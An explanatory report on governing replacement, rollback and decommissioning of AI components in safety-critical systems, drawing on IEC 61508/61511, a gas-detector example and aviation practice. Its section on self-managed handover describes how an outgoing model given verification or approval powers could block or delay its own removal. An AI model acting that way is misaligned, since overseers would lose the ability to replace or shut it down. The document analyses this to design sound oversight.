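# Who should control the replacement and decommissioning of AI components in safety-critical systems

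## Safety-critical systems, AI components and what replacing one involves

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage their surroundings. Examples include flight controls and the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Some of these systems now contain an AI component, such as a detector, a controller or a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's written instructions. Eventually someone has to decide when to install a new version, when to remove the old one, and whether the result is safe. Aircraft, industrial plant and medical devices have long had rules about who makes these decisions. How do those rules divide authority over an AI component, and may the component itself hold any of it?

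### A gas-leak detector due for replacement

Take a gas plant with a learned leak detector on the wall. Such detectors have existed for over a decade: MSA (2014), in *GASSONIC OBSERVER-i Ultrasonic Gas Leak Detector*, introduced one that picks up the ultrasound of gas escaping under pressure. Its neural network trained on recordings of real leaks and of industrial background noise, according to General Monitors' *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) (General Monitors is part of MSA). The instruction manual, General Monitors' *Observer i Ultrasonic Gas Leak Detector* (2021), describes two modes. In Enhanced Mode the network decides whether a sound is a leak. Classic Mode involves no learning, and the alarm simply goes off when the sound passes a level that the user has set. Suppose the plant's owner now wants to swap this detector for a newer model with a differently trained network. (The detector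 is real. The newer model is an invention for the example.)

Raising the alarm is part of a safety function, an action that brings a hazardous process to a safe state or keeps it there. A safe state is one in which the system causes no harm, which here might mean that a valve is closed. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the main international standard in this field, defines a system as safety-related if it has to perform such functions to keep risk at an accepted level. Whether the detector is safety-related therefore depends on what the plant relies on it to do. The same detector might not be safety-related if it were installed only to help technicians find small leaks.

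Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university compendium, gives the figures for functions needed less than once a year. SIL 1 allows a probability of failure on demand between one in a hundred and one in ten. Both limits fall by a factor of ten with each higher level, so a SIL 3 function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the number of demands per year by this probability gives the yearly rate at which the function fails to respond to a hazard. If a serious leak occurs every two years and the failure probability is 1 in 2,000, the function fails to respond to a leak about once in 4,000 years.

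The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from microphone to valve, so a single device can at most be suitable for use in a function of that level. General Monitors uses the wording "SIL 3 suitable" for the detector's certificate, although Lundteigen reads the current edition of the standard as not permitting AI at all.

The network arrives from the factory already trained and needs no training on site. Engineers call a model locked if its parameters do not change while it is in service, and the example treats this network as locked. A locked model still needs a fallback, meaning whatever performs the function, or makes it unnecessary, once the AI component is gone. Classic Mode is a decent fallback in a quiet plant, where General Monitors gives it a range of 24 metres for a standard methane leak, against 28 with the network. In very loud surroundings, its range is 7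 metres, against 17 with the network. A circle with a radius of 7 metres has about a sixth of the area of one with a radius of 17, so the fallback could leave most of the monitored area uncovered. Classic Mode is also part of the same detector as the network, so technicians who remove the detector remove both.

Four parties have a stake in replacing an AI component. The manufacturer designs and trains the component and keeps some control over it after the sale. General Monitors' warranty, for example, excludes detectors modified without its approval. The operator owns or runs the plant, is responsible for safety over the plant's whole life and, as Lundteigen notes, may use the equipment for 10 to 30 years. An independent assessor, often a certification company such as TÜV or Exida, checks the work of the other two. One such check is the functional safety assessment, in which people independent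 of the work judge whether it has achieved the required safety. The regulator can keep a product off the market or order a plant to stop.

### Update, rollback, replacement, decommissioning

People say "replacing the model" of four different events, and the risks differ.

An update changes the version of a component that stays in its role. Even an improved version can cause problems, as with Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found the newer version significantly better overall, but the newer version also gave higher scores. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a later review of such programs, the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and keeping the old cut-off reduced specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly clears)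 from 45.8% to 23.1%. Recalibrating the cut-off restored 90% sensitivity, though with no significant gain in specificity over the old version. Whoever approves an update therefore has to check everything that uses the component's output.

A rollback returns a system to an earlier approved version. This is often safe, but the earlier approval assumed particular operating conditions. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, researchers ran unchanged breast-cancer models on images from before and after an update to the imaging software. Two models did better on the new images and one did worse. An old model restored to a plant that has since changed may likewise receive inputs that nobody tested it on.

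In a replacement, a different component takes over the role. Replacements differ from updates partly in how the new component is trained. A manufacturer that updates its own model can train the new version to stay compatible with the old one. *RAGFlip* (2026), a study of search components, measures which individual queries get worse when an independently trained component takes over without that adjustment. The gas plant's new detector is a replacement in this sense. New parameters from General Monitors for the existing box would be an update.

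Decommissioning takes a component out of service for good, with or without a successor. The main question is whether anything still depends on the component's function. A plant can scrap its gas detector once it has emptied its gas lines, but it needs something in the detector's place while it still holds gas. The safety life cycle that Lundteigen describes lists decommissioning separately from modification and includes a stage for assessing the preparations before dismantling.

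One project can involve replacement, update, rollback and decommissioning, and each needs its own decision. For example, an owner might replace an old detector, update the new one a month later, roll back that update after a run of false alarms, and then scrap the old detector, which had been kept as a spare.

### Why taking a component out is a hazard in itself

While technicians change the detector, which may take an hour or a day, gas remains in the pipes and the plant has less protection. Lundteigen therefore lists as a basic demand of functional safety that other measures always compensate for a safety function that is out of service, and that somebody monitors those measures. In the gas plant, this could mean a person walking the area with a portable detector, or a lower pressure until the new unit has passed its tests. The detector also outputs a fixed current of 3 milliamperes to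 signal "unit inhibit", so the control room can tell a disabled detector from a working one that has found no gas.

Stopping the process first would remove the problem, but stopping is often unsafe. A robot halfway through lifting a patient cannot just cut its motors. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft framework for governing autonomous robots, separates withdrawing a system's authority from physically stopping it and proposes a graduated transition between the two. The response also depends on the cause. If the robot suddenly leaves the conditions it is cleared for, the transition starts at once, while slow drift in its surroundings leads to a new certification or a revision of its permitted conditions.

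In 1995, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 accidents and near-accidents involving control systems. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% (about seven) and inadequate specification of 44% (about fifteen), according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and does not show how many changes went well. HSE kept the analysis unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and judged its lessons still valid, but the analysis covers conventional control systems, not learned ones.

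Keeping the old component also carries risks. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* reports that a program for reading chest X-rays missed a lung nodule that turned out to be cancer. A newer version found the nodule when the researchers ran the same image through it.

### Six powers over a change

Several people usually each hold part of the control over a replacement, so it helps to divide that control into six powers.

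| Power | Example in the gas plant |
|---|---|
| Propose the change | A maintenance engineer asks for the newer detector after repeated false alarms. |
| Analyse its impact | A safety engineer documents what the swap could do to safety, such as a shorter range near the compressors. |
| Approve it | A manager with authority over safety equipment signs the change and sets conditions. |
| Carry it out | Technicians inhibit the old unit, mount the new one and set its sensitivity. |
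| Verify the result | A tester plays an ultrasonic signal at the new unit and checks that the alarm reaches the control room. |
| Withdraw the component | A shift supervisor takes the new unit out of service when it fails a later test. |

Engineers call the second row an impact analysis, a documented study made before the change. One person can hold several of these powers, and a small plant may have no choice. Still, the powers are easy to separate, and different people need them at different times. A manager can take a month over approval, but the power to withdraw is of little use if nobody on the night shift has it.

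Verification matters for an AI component even when it has a good test record. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms. Researchers then ran it on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the incoming data differed enough from the earlier data to require a new threshold. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends this kind of trial, known as shadow evaluation, for software updates, along with a rollback plan.

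### Self-managed handover, by degrees

A self-managed handover is a design in which the outgoing model itself exercises one or more of the six powers over its own replacement. Designs differ greatly in how much they give it:

- Degree 0: the model supplies logs, which people read. It holds none of the powers, so this is the baseline and not yet self-management. The real gas detector sits here, with its stored record of faults, alarms, calibration and maintenance.
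- Degree 1: the model advises. It proposes a change, perhaps because its inputs no longer resemble its training data, or it drafts part of the impact analysis. People can ignore it.
- Degree 2: the model carries out steps that others have approved, such as passing its current settings to the successor or moving work across in stages.
- Degree 3: the model tests its successor, and its verdict counts as verification.
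- Degree 4: the model has a say in approval or in its own withdrawal, so that it can delay or refuse its removal.

The ranking is based on the powers the design gives the model, but in practice a lower degree can turn into a higher one. If the handover cannot finish until the old model has approved the new one, a degree 3 model can delay its removal indefinitely by withholding approval. A degree 2 model can do the same if nobody else can transfer the settings. A useful check on any such design is whether the handover would still finish if the outgoing model did nothing. If it would not, the model can block its own removal, whatever the documents call its role.

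A component may also be able to take itself out of service without being able to keep itself in service. The gas detector comes close to this. Every 15 minutes it plays a test sound to its own microphone, and after three failures in a row it signals a fault. A fixed routine does this without involving the network. Such a component can leave a plant unprotected at a bad moment, but people can remove it without having to overrule it.

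### How an AI component differs from ordinary software

Engineers have distrusted new technology in safety functions before. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many engineers preferred hardwired relays. They argued that software was less transparent, that its faults could stay hidden for years, and that people could change it too easily. The industry answered with explicit specifications, restricted programming languages and step-by-step checks of the code against the specification.

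Learned components weaken that answer. According to Lundteigen, the specification of an AI system is implicit in its training data, and an engineer cannot review the result line by line. For example, nobody wrote down what a gas leak sounds like. This makes impact analysis harder. An analyst can compare two versions of ordinary software and trace what the changed lines affect, but comparing two neural networks yields many changed numbers and little idea of what they do. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift in newer guidance for vehicles from the implementation to the data and tooling. Conventional functional safety standards have traditionally failed to deal with these features of learned software, according to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025).

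A retrained version can also fail in new places. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip as the reverse. A new model can have many of both and still score higher on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

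$$\text{NFR} = \Pr[\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right}]$$

and study flips across successive releases of small open language models. On one set of programming problems the old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the tasks, depending on the pair, and each new model failed 10 to 17 of those. That puts the rate at 8% or more for every pair, in updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. These are general-purpose models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the percentages do not carry over to a gas detector. The pattern is what matters for an approver: a better average does not show that the new component still handles every case the old one did.

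Sheng and Lu tried to predict the flips and send just those cases back to the old model, rerouting the riskiest 10% of requests. No warning signal worked best across all tasks and updates. Rerouting also loses answers that the new model gets right, so only one of the three update-and-task combinations they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

The remaining difference is that some AI components can represent their own replacement. The gas detector's network cannot, since it only takes in sound and outputs a judgement about leaks. A recent language model in a control room may read the maintenance plan that schedules its removal, reason about it in text and, if it has access to the plant's tools, act on that reasoning. How such models behave when they face replacement is an empirical question. Their behaviour matters to the design from degree 1 upwards, because the advice or the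 test verdict then comes from the component due for replacement.

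## Industrial plant: every change needs authorisation from outside the component

A gas plant that replaces its leak detector would normally follow two international standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems of every kind, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and gas production sites. Under both, work on a safety system may start only after the possible effects of the change have been analysed and that particular change has been authorised.

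The wording below comes from IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of Part 1 of IEC 61508, and from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1. The editions now in force date from 2010 and 2016 respectively, and a plant should take the exact wording from those. The main steps survived the 2010 revision, at least for software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian printing of the international technical report TR 5469, describes the 2010 edition's measures for modifying software, which still begin with an impact analysis and continue with fresh verification of every module the change affects.

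### The argument for approving changes one at a time

Some failures are random, such as a part wearing out, and engineers can estimate how often they happen. Others are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause such as a design mistake. TR 5469 repeats IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure as one that engineers can eliminate only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. But modifications also introduce new systematic faults. A second detector of the same type offers little protection because it has the same fault, so the best time to look for the fault is before making the change.

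Evidence of safety is also specific to a particular version of a system. When engineers test a detector, they learn how it behaves with particular parameters in a particular plant. After a change, somebody has to work out which evidence no longer applies. If a model keeps improving itself in service, its behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" behaviour (TR 5469), and the original tests lose their value even though nobody made a mistake.

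This argument is stronger for learned components. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design each protective measure so that they can test it separately. TR 5469 notes that a trained network does not allow this, because training examples added to address one risk can affect how the network handles another. The negative flips that Sheng and Lu measured show the same problem in a network's outputs. For example, if a manufacturer retrains a leak detector to ignore a noisy compressor, the new network may start to miss some leaks near compressors.

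Whether it is safe to swap the detector on a given day depends on whether the neighbouring detector is also out of service, who is working near the pipes and what the shutdown logic does with the alarm. The plant's management can find all this out, but the manufacturer usually can't, and a network whose only input is sound has no way to.

Authorisation takes time, so if the new network does catch more leaks, the plant keeps the worse detector until the approval comes through. A defender of the procedure can reply that the plant can run at lower pressure or stop in the meantime, which costs money but does not rely on an unproven component. This reply is fairly strong for a gas plant, but weaker where stopping is itself dangerous, as with the robot halfway through lifting a patient.

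Approving changes does not catch every error either. HSE attributed more of the accidents it analysed to inadequate specification than to later changes. An approver who compares a new detector with a bad specification will approve a bad detector, unless the procedure requires someone to recheck the specification. IEC 61508 provides for this recheck.

### Modification under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

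IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from the first concept to decommissioning. Modification is phase 15, and clause 7.16 of IEC's draft sets out the procedure:

1. The organisation plans its procedures before it modifies anything.
2. Someone issues an authorised request, the only thing that can start the work. It describes the hazards that the change may affect, the proposed change to hardware and software, and the reasons. Typical reasons are performance below target, a recurring fault, new legislation or a change to the plant itself.
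3. An analyst studies the impact on every safety-related system, both during the work and after it. The study has to take account of other modifications going on at the same time, and it includes enough hazard and risk analysis to show how much of the earlier work needs redoing.
4. Someone with authority decides. Authorisation "shall be dependent on the results of the impact analysis", so a manager cannot sign first and collect the analysis later.
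5. If the change affects functional safety, the project goes back to an appropriate earlier phase and repeats every phase after it.
6. The organisation keeps a chronological log with the request, the impact analysis, the renewed verification and validation, and all the documents affected.

Step 4 gives the analyst a good deal of influence, because a manager who depends on the analysis will miss whatever the analyst missed. Clause 7.16 does not itself require the analyst and the manager to be different people.

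Step 5 requires more than a signature, because the project must return to the "appropriate" phase of the life cycle. A new mounting bracket may need only a fresh installation check, while a new network may send the project back to the hazard analysis, which IEC notes can produce a different safety integrity level. Choosing the phase takes judgement, and for a learned component the right one may not exist. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, list phases that an AI component inside a safety function would need, including data preparation, training, testing of the trained model, monitoring for drift and a decision on retraining. They point out that existing functional safety standards do not cover these. An engineer who traces a missed leak to a gap in the training recordings therefore has no training-data phase to return to.

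Myklebust and colleagues propose a design that fills part of the gap and keeps approval outside the model. One component monitors the AI, another retrains it offline and supplies a re-verified replacement, and a supervisor controls the updates. They want the supervisor to be a human, to support trust in the application.

Clause 17 of IEC 61511-1 follows the same pattern with some practical additions. The plant has to record tests showing that the change works and that it has not harmed the parts nobody meant to change. Qualified people do the work, and the people it affects should receive notice and training.

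IEC 61511-1 also exempts "replacement in kind", such as exchanging a cracked detector for an identical one, from the procedure for managing modifications. This exemption is risky for learned components. Two detectors can share a housing, a connector and even a part number while running differently trained networks, and a storekeeper would reasonably take them for the same thing. To use the exemption safely, a plant needs to treat the network's version as part of the detector's identity.

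### Decommissioning with the gas still on

Clause 7.17 of IEC's draft deals with scrapping the equipment that a safety system protects. It repeats most of the modification procedure, including the authorised request, a decision based on the impact analysis, and the log. The analysis must also cover neighbouring equipment and its safety systems. The clause also calls for a plan, prepared before the work starts, for closing down and dismantling the safety systems.

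The detector's case, in which the safety device is removed but the plant stays, is closer to clause 18 of IEC 61511-1, which covers taking a safety system out of active service. One of the clause's two objectives is that the required safety functions "remain operational during decommissioning activities". The word "required" allows a detector to be scrapped once the gas lines are empty.

Even a short gap in protection matters. The gas plant in the earlier example has a serious leak every two years, and its protection fails to respond to one about once in 4,000 years. Suppose technicians leave the area unprotected for one eight-hour shift. Two years have 17,520 hours, so the chance of a serious leak during that shift is 8 in 17,520, or about 1 in 2,200. That is nearly twice the risk of a serious leak with no response in a whole year of normal operation. The calculation assumes that leaks are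 no more likely during maintenance than at other times, so it probably understates the risk.

### How independent the assessor has to be

The organisation that runs the procedure also authorises the change, and it may be in a hurry. Clause 8 of IEC's draft therefore adds a functional safety assessment. The assessors have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, and they recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. They do not sign the change, so their power depends on how hard it is for a manager to ignore a written recommendation to reject it.

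Two tables set the minimum independence of the assessors. One goes by the consequence if the safety system fails when needed, and it covers most phases, including modification and decommissioning. The other goes by SIL and covers the phase in which engineers design and build the system. The two scales measure different things, but the pattern of the entries is the same:

| Consequence of failure (modification, decommissioning) | SIL (design and construction) | Minimum for a familiar design | Minimum for a new or complex design |
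|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| C: several deaths | 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The last column applies when the plant has little experience with similar designs, the design or technology is new, or the system is complex or unstandardised. A plant's first learned detector would usually meet at least one of these conditions, so in the middle two rows an AI component tends to need a more independent assessor than a conventional component does. The AI component could move back a column once the plant has more experience with similar designs.

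The minimums are "highly recommended" in the 1997 draft, and a company that falls below them should explain why in writing. An independent organisation can be part of the same company if its management and resources are separate from those of the people responsible for the main development.

The process industry's version is less strict about how often assessments must take place. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 requires at least one, before the hazards are first present. It suggests others after modifications and before decommissioning, but only in a note.

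The assessors also examine tools. In IEC's draft, design and assessment tools, such as compilers, "should themselves be subject to the functional safety assessment". IEC 61511-1 requires this for development and production tools, including test equipment and simulators. How closely the assessors examine a tool depends on its effect on safety. For a measuring instrument, they might check its calibration, operating history and list of known defects.

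The rule applies more widely now that AI can help with the paperwork. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI assistants to classify failures and to spot conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses. If the safety engineer lets a language model draft the impact analysis, the model becomes a tool in a life-cycle activity. Its operating history and known defects then fall within the assessor's review, although the defects are harder to list for a language model than for a simple instrument such as a pressure gauge.

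### Does "not recommended" mean forbidden?

All this assumes that a plant may use an AI component in a safety function. Table A.2 in Part 3 of IEC 61508, the part on software, lists techniques for software architecture. One row covers "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and the next covers dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The post gives no rating for dynamic reconfiguration.

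On the permissive reading, "not recommended" is a warning that an engineer can override with a justification. In the independence tables, IEC defines the same label as advice against a choice, and anyone who makes that choice anyway should give reasons. If the label means the same in Table A.2, a manufacturer may put a neural network in a SIL 3 function with a justification that convinces the assessor. The gas detector's "SIL 3 suitable" certificate fits this reading but does not prove it, since the detector also has a mode without learning.

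Lundteigen reads the standard as not permitting AI. TR 5469 gives this reading some support by remarking that certain international standards explicitly forbid AI technology, though it does not name them. There is also a practical argument that doesn't depend on the table. According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse, and statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. A manufacturer may therefore be free to write a justification but have no accepted method for supporting it.

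The permissive reading fits the wording better, but the strict one may well describe practice at SIL 3 and 4, where the assessor has the most reason to refuse.

The row's title is a problem for both sides because it refers to AI that corrects faults, and a leak detector corrects none. Analog Devices quotes Part 7 of the standard as describing AI that supports "supervisory actions", which sounds closer to a system that manages its own repair than to one that listens for gas. On a narrow reading, Table A.2 therefore has no entry for the detector's network. TR 5469 lists both rows as under review for future editions. For dynamic reconfiguration, it distinguishes between a robot that changes its own weights as it learns and regular updates that follow a managed process. A locked detector that technicians replace belongs with the managed updates.

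### What TR 5469 adds, and what Ladkin finds missing

TR 5469 sorts AI components in more detail, using two separate factors. The first is how the component affects safety. At usage level A1, the AI makes automated decisions inside a safety function. Level A2 covers AI inside a safety-related system that makes no such decisions, for instance in diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. Level C covers AI with an indirect effect, and level D covers AI that cannot affect the safety function because the two are sufficiently separated.

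The second is how well existing methods can deal with the technology. Engineers can develop and review a class I component with existing functional safety standards. For class II, they need additional methods, which they can identify. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. The detector's network is at level A1 because it decides whether a sound is a leak. TR 5469 describes deep learning models as likely to fall in class II or III. Its worked example, a road vehicle's camera network that detects pedestrians, is class II at level A1.

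A footnote to this classification is the most important part for replacement. Under it, components at levels A to C may learn only offline, during development, and only those at level D can learn in service. A component with any influence on a safety function therefore changes in separate steps, each of which gives people a version to test and approve.

TR 5469 adds that the impact analysis should cover whether the AI component suits the operating context it is going into, and that planners should work out in advance which events, such as a detected anomaly, could trigger a change. It suggests a "model change protocol" that lists the actions to take in each case but does not approve the changes.

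TR 5469 is a technical report, so it is not binding, although Ladkin says that courts and other outside bodies still treat such documents as a guide to good practice. His main criticism is that its description of an AI system does not fit adaptive control. In the 1990s, for example, NASA flew an MD-11 airliner with a neural network that turned the pilot's ordinary control inputs into changes in engine thrust, as a backup for aircraft that had lost their control surfaces. The network was trained on the ground and kept learning in flight.

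Ladkin reads TR 5469 as describing an AI system that consists of a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it to produce, for example, a prediction. On this reading, the algorithm has no safety role of its own. An adaptive controller, by contrast, contains the neural network and sends commands directly to the actuators, so a wrong command can cause harm. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 leaves the safety of adaptive controllers unresolved.

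Part of this criticism no longer applies, because the passages Ladkin quotes differ from the Bureau of Indian Standards text. That text describes a model and its parameters instead of an algorithm and a model, and recognises that the parameters often hold the safety-relevant knowledge. This description fits a neural controller reasonably well. His conclusion still holds for controllers that learn in service, but for a simpler reason: the classification has no place for them at any level where they could affect safety. Approving each change has the same difficulty because, unlike a gas detector, a controller that adapts throughout a flight has no fixed version to approve.

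### Where the new editions stand

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication but not yet in force. A listing by Albania's standards body, DPS, titled *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, shows that the final draft of Part 2, which covers hardware and systems, was registered on 29 May 2026. Genorma's catalogue entry, also titled *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, gives 13 November 2026 as the end of voting. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the whole edition.

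The new edition will address AI in its scope. In a draft from BSI, the British standards body, IEC 61508 applies to class I, and to class II when combined with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That passage does not mention class III. If the wording survives, the strict reading would be hard to maintain for class I and II components.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, was also still in preparation in 2026. Its first part contains requirements where TR 5469 had only information, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project entry, describes it as a companion to the existing functional safety standards. The third part contains examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a Serbian listing. Until both documents are out, a plant with a class II detector has to work with the 2010 edition and the advice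 in TR 5469.

### Replacing the gas detector, step by step

Suppose the detector hangs near the compressors, a large leak there could kill several people, and the plant has never used the newer network. IEC 61511-1 leaves who does what to safety planning and national regulations, so the job titles below are one reasonable arrangement.

The maintenance engineer can propose changes. After a run of false alarms, she writes a request that identifies the hazard (an undetected leak near the compressors), the change (a new detector, with its network version) and the reason. The plant's functional safety manager authorises the request, which only starts the analysis. He also rules out the like-for-like exemption because the network is different.

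The safety engineer has the power to analyse the impact. He asks the manufacturer which recordings the network was trained on and whether they included compressors like the plant's. He has the manufacturer run old recordings of real leaks through both networks and count the leaks that only the old one catches. He checks the new detector's range in loud surroundings against the layout of the detectors. He also finds that another team plans to overhaul a compressor in the same week, which would change the background noise just as the new detector starts work. In his report, he recommends waiting until the overhaul is finished. He also shows that the new detector leaves one corner uncovered, so the project goes back to the design phase, where a second detector is added.

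Before the plant manager approves the change, an assessor from an independent organisation reviews the analysis and the plan, since several possible deaths and an unfamiliar technology put the plant in the strictest column for consequence C. The assessor recommends qualified acceptance, with the old detector staying in service until the new ones have passed their tests. The plant manager could overrule this recommendation but would have to defend that decision in writing, and she makes it a condition of her approval. No regulator has signed anything so far. National law may require a regulator's approval, and where it does, the law takes precedence over IEC 61511.

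To make the change, technicians mount the new detectors beside the old one and leave the new alarms disconnected from the shutdown valve, so that the plant never depends on an untested device. During the hour it takes to rewire the alarm, a colleague stands by with a portable gas detector and a radio, and is authorised to call for a shutdown.

A tester from outside the installation team verifies the result by playing an ultrasonic signal at each new detector and tracing it through to the valve. He cannot reuse the plant's original commissioning procedure unchanged, because it closes the valve completely and would stop production. IEC warns against assuming that such procedures suit a running plant. The tester therefore moves the valve only partway and schedules the full test for the next shutdown. The assessor checks the calibration of the tester's sound source, since it is also a tool.

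The shift supervisor and the plant manager share the power to withdraw a detector. If a new detector misbehaves, the shift supervisor can take it out of service at once, without the plant manager's signature, under a written bypass procedure that also sets out what protects the area in the meantime. Permanently removing the detector requires a new request, as does putting the old one back, because neither standard's modification clause exempts a rollback. A sensible plant manager would include the rollback in the original approval.

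The technicians dismantle the old detector last. Before they do, the safety engineer checks whether anything else uses its signal and finds that its alarm starts a ventilation fan in the next building. The technicians connect the fan to a new detector before dismantling the old one, and the functional safety manager then closes the log. The old network contributed only one thing to the replacement process, a record of faults and alarms that the maintenance engineer attached to her request.

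## Aviation: manufacturer, regulator and airline each hold part of the decision

In the gas plant, the plant manager could approve the new detector herself unless national law required a regulator's signature. An airline has less freedom to change the software in its aircraft. The manufacturer designs a change, and either the regulator or a design organisation under the regulator's supervision approves it. The airline then decides whether to install it, unless the regulator has made it compulsory, and a qualified engineer certifies the aircraft before it flies again. European and American law divide the decision in much the same way.

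### Designing and approving a change

A regulator approves an airliner's design, including its software, by issuing a type certificate. The certificate's holder, such as Airbus, may design changes to that design. Another company may also do this, but it needs its own supplemental type certificate for a major change. An airline with no design approval may not alter its aircraft's flight-control software.

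Part 21, the section of EU aviation law on certifying designs, classifies design changes as minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's mass, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects its airworthiness. Any other change is major. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves most major changes itself. A design organisation can approve minor changes if it has the necessary privilege, which EASA can extend to certain kinds of major change.

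So aviation does not require someone outside the manufacturer to approve every change. The designer of a minor change and the person who approves it may work for the same company. EASA relies on having inspected the company's procedures, which must include a check of the evidence by someone independent of the designer. This leaves EASA's specialists more time for riskier changes. The weak point is the classification, because a company that wrongly classes a change as minor can approve it without EASA reviewing it.

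### Problem reports, new versions and loading under DO-178C

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard that regulators accept as a way of showing compliance. It grades software by the worst effect of a failure, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). Developers have to produce more evidence for stricter levels.

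When someone finds a fault, the developer opens a problem report that identifies the software version, describes the fault and records what the developer did about it. A version can be approved with problems still open, but the developer must disclose them and explain why they are acceptable. Anyone who later considers withdrawing the version can start from those disclosed problems.

Nobody may alter an approved version in place. A change produces a new version, which the developer must be able to trace to the old one and to the reason for the change. The developer also assesses how the change affects safety requirements and repeats the work from the first step it affects, much as IEC 61508 requires a project to return to an earlier phase.

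DO-178C has special requirements for field-loadable software, which technicians can load without removing the computer from the aircraft. Designers have to deal with corrupted or incomplete loads, software that does not match the computer or the aircraft, and a loading function that switches on by accident. They also have to consider what happens if the display shows the wrong software version. An AI component that reports its own version number would need the same precaution, since a technician who trusts a wrong number could leave the old model in place.

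### Loading the software and releasing the aircraft

The airline is responsible for keeping its aircraft airworthy, so its staff order the work. An approved maintenance organisation, which may belong to the airline, loads the software and tests the installation. Its authorised staff then sign a certificate of release to service, and the aircraft may not fly without one.

The person who signs can confirm that the right version is in the right computer and that the tests passed, but cannot judge whether the elevator logic is sound and is not asked to. With a learned component, the signer would know even less about whether the software is sound, because the usual installation tests would reveal little about how a network performs in conditions the aircraft has not yet encountered.

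A regulator can override the airline's choice with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. An airline may operate an affected aircraft only as the directive allows. It can propose another way of dealing with the hazard, and according to EASA's *NPA 2025-02(C)* (2025), any operator or owner of an aircraft registered in a member state may apply. EASA decides whether the alternative is good enough.

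### The A320 rollback of November 2025

In November 2025, airlines had to remove a software version from the flight controls of Airbus A320-family aircraft almost overnight. The software did not use machine learning, but the case shows how aviation withdraws a component that regulators have already approved.

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of American accident records. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the American investigators' early view that the drop probably happened during a switch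 between elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll.

JetBlue traced the fault to one ELAC, replaced it, tested the system and recorded it as fit for service. Replacing the computer fixes a random failure, but it does not fix a systematic one if the new computer runs the same software.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls and that it had asked airlines to take immediate precautions. Its alert concerned ELACs with software version L104. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) made the request compulsory the same day, without the usual full consultation. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

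The directive took effect at the end of 29 November. Airlines had to return each affected aircraft from L104 to the earlier version, L103+, before its next flight. The only exception allowed each aircraft up to three ferry flights, without passengers, to reach a place where technicians could do the work. These flights could not use the permission that lets twin-engined aircraft fly far from a diversion airport. The directive also prohibited airlines from reinstalling L104 on these aircraft.

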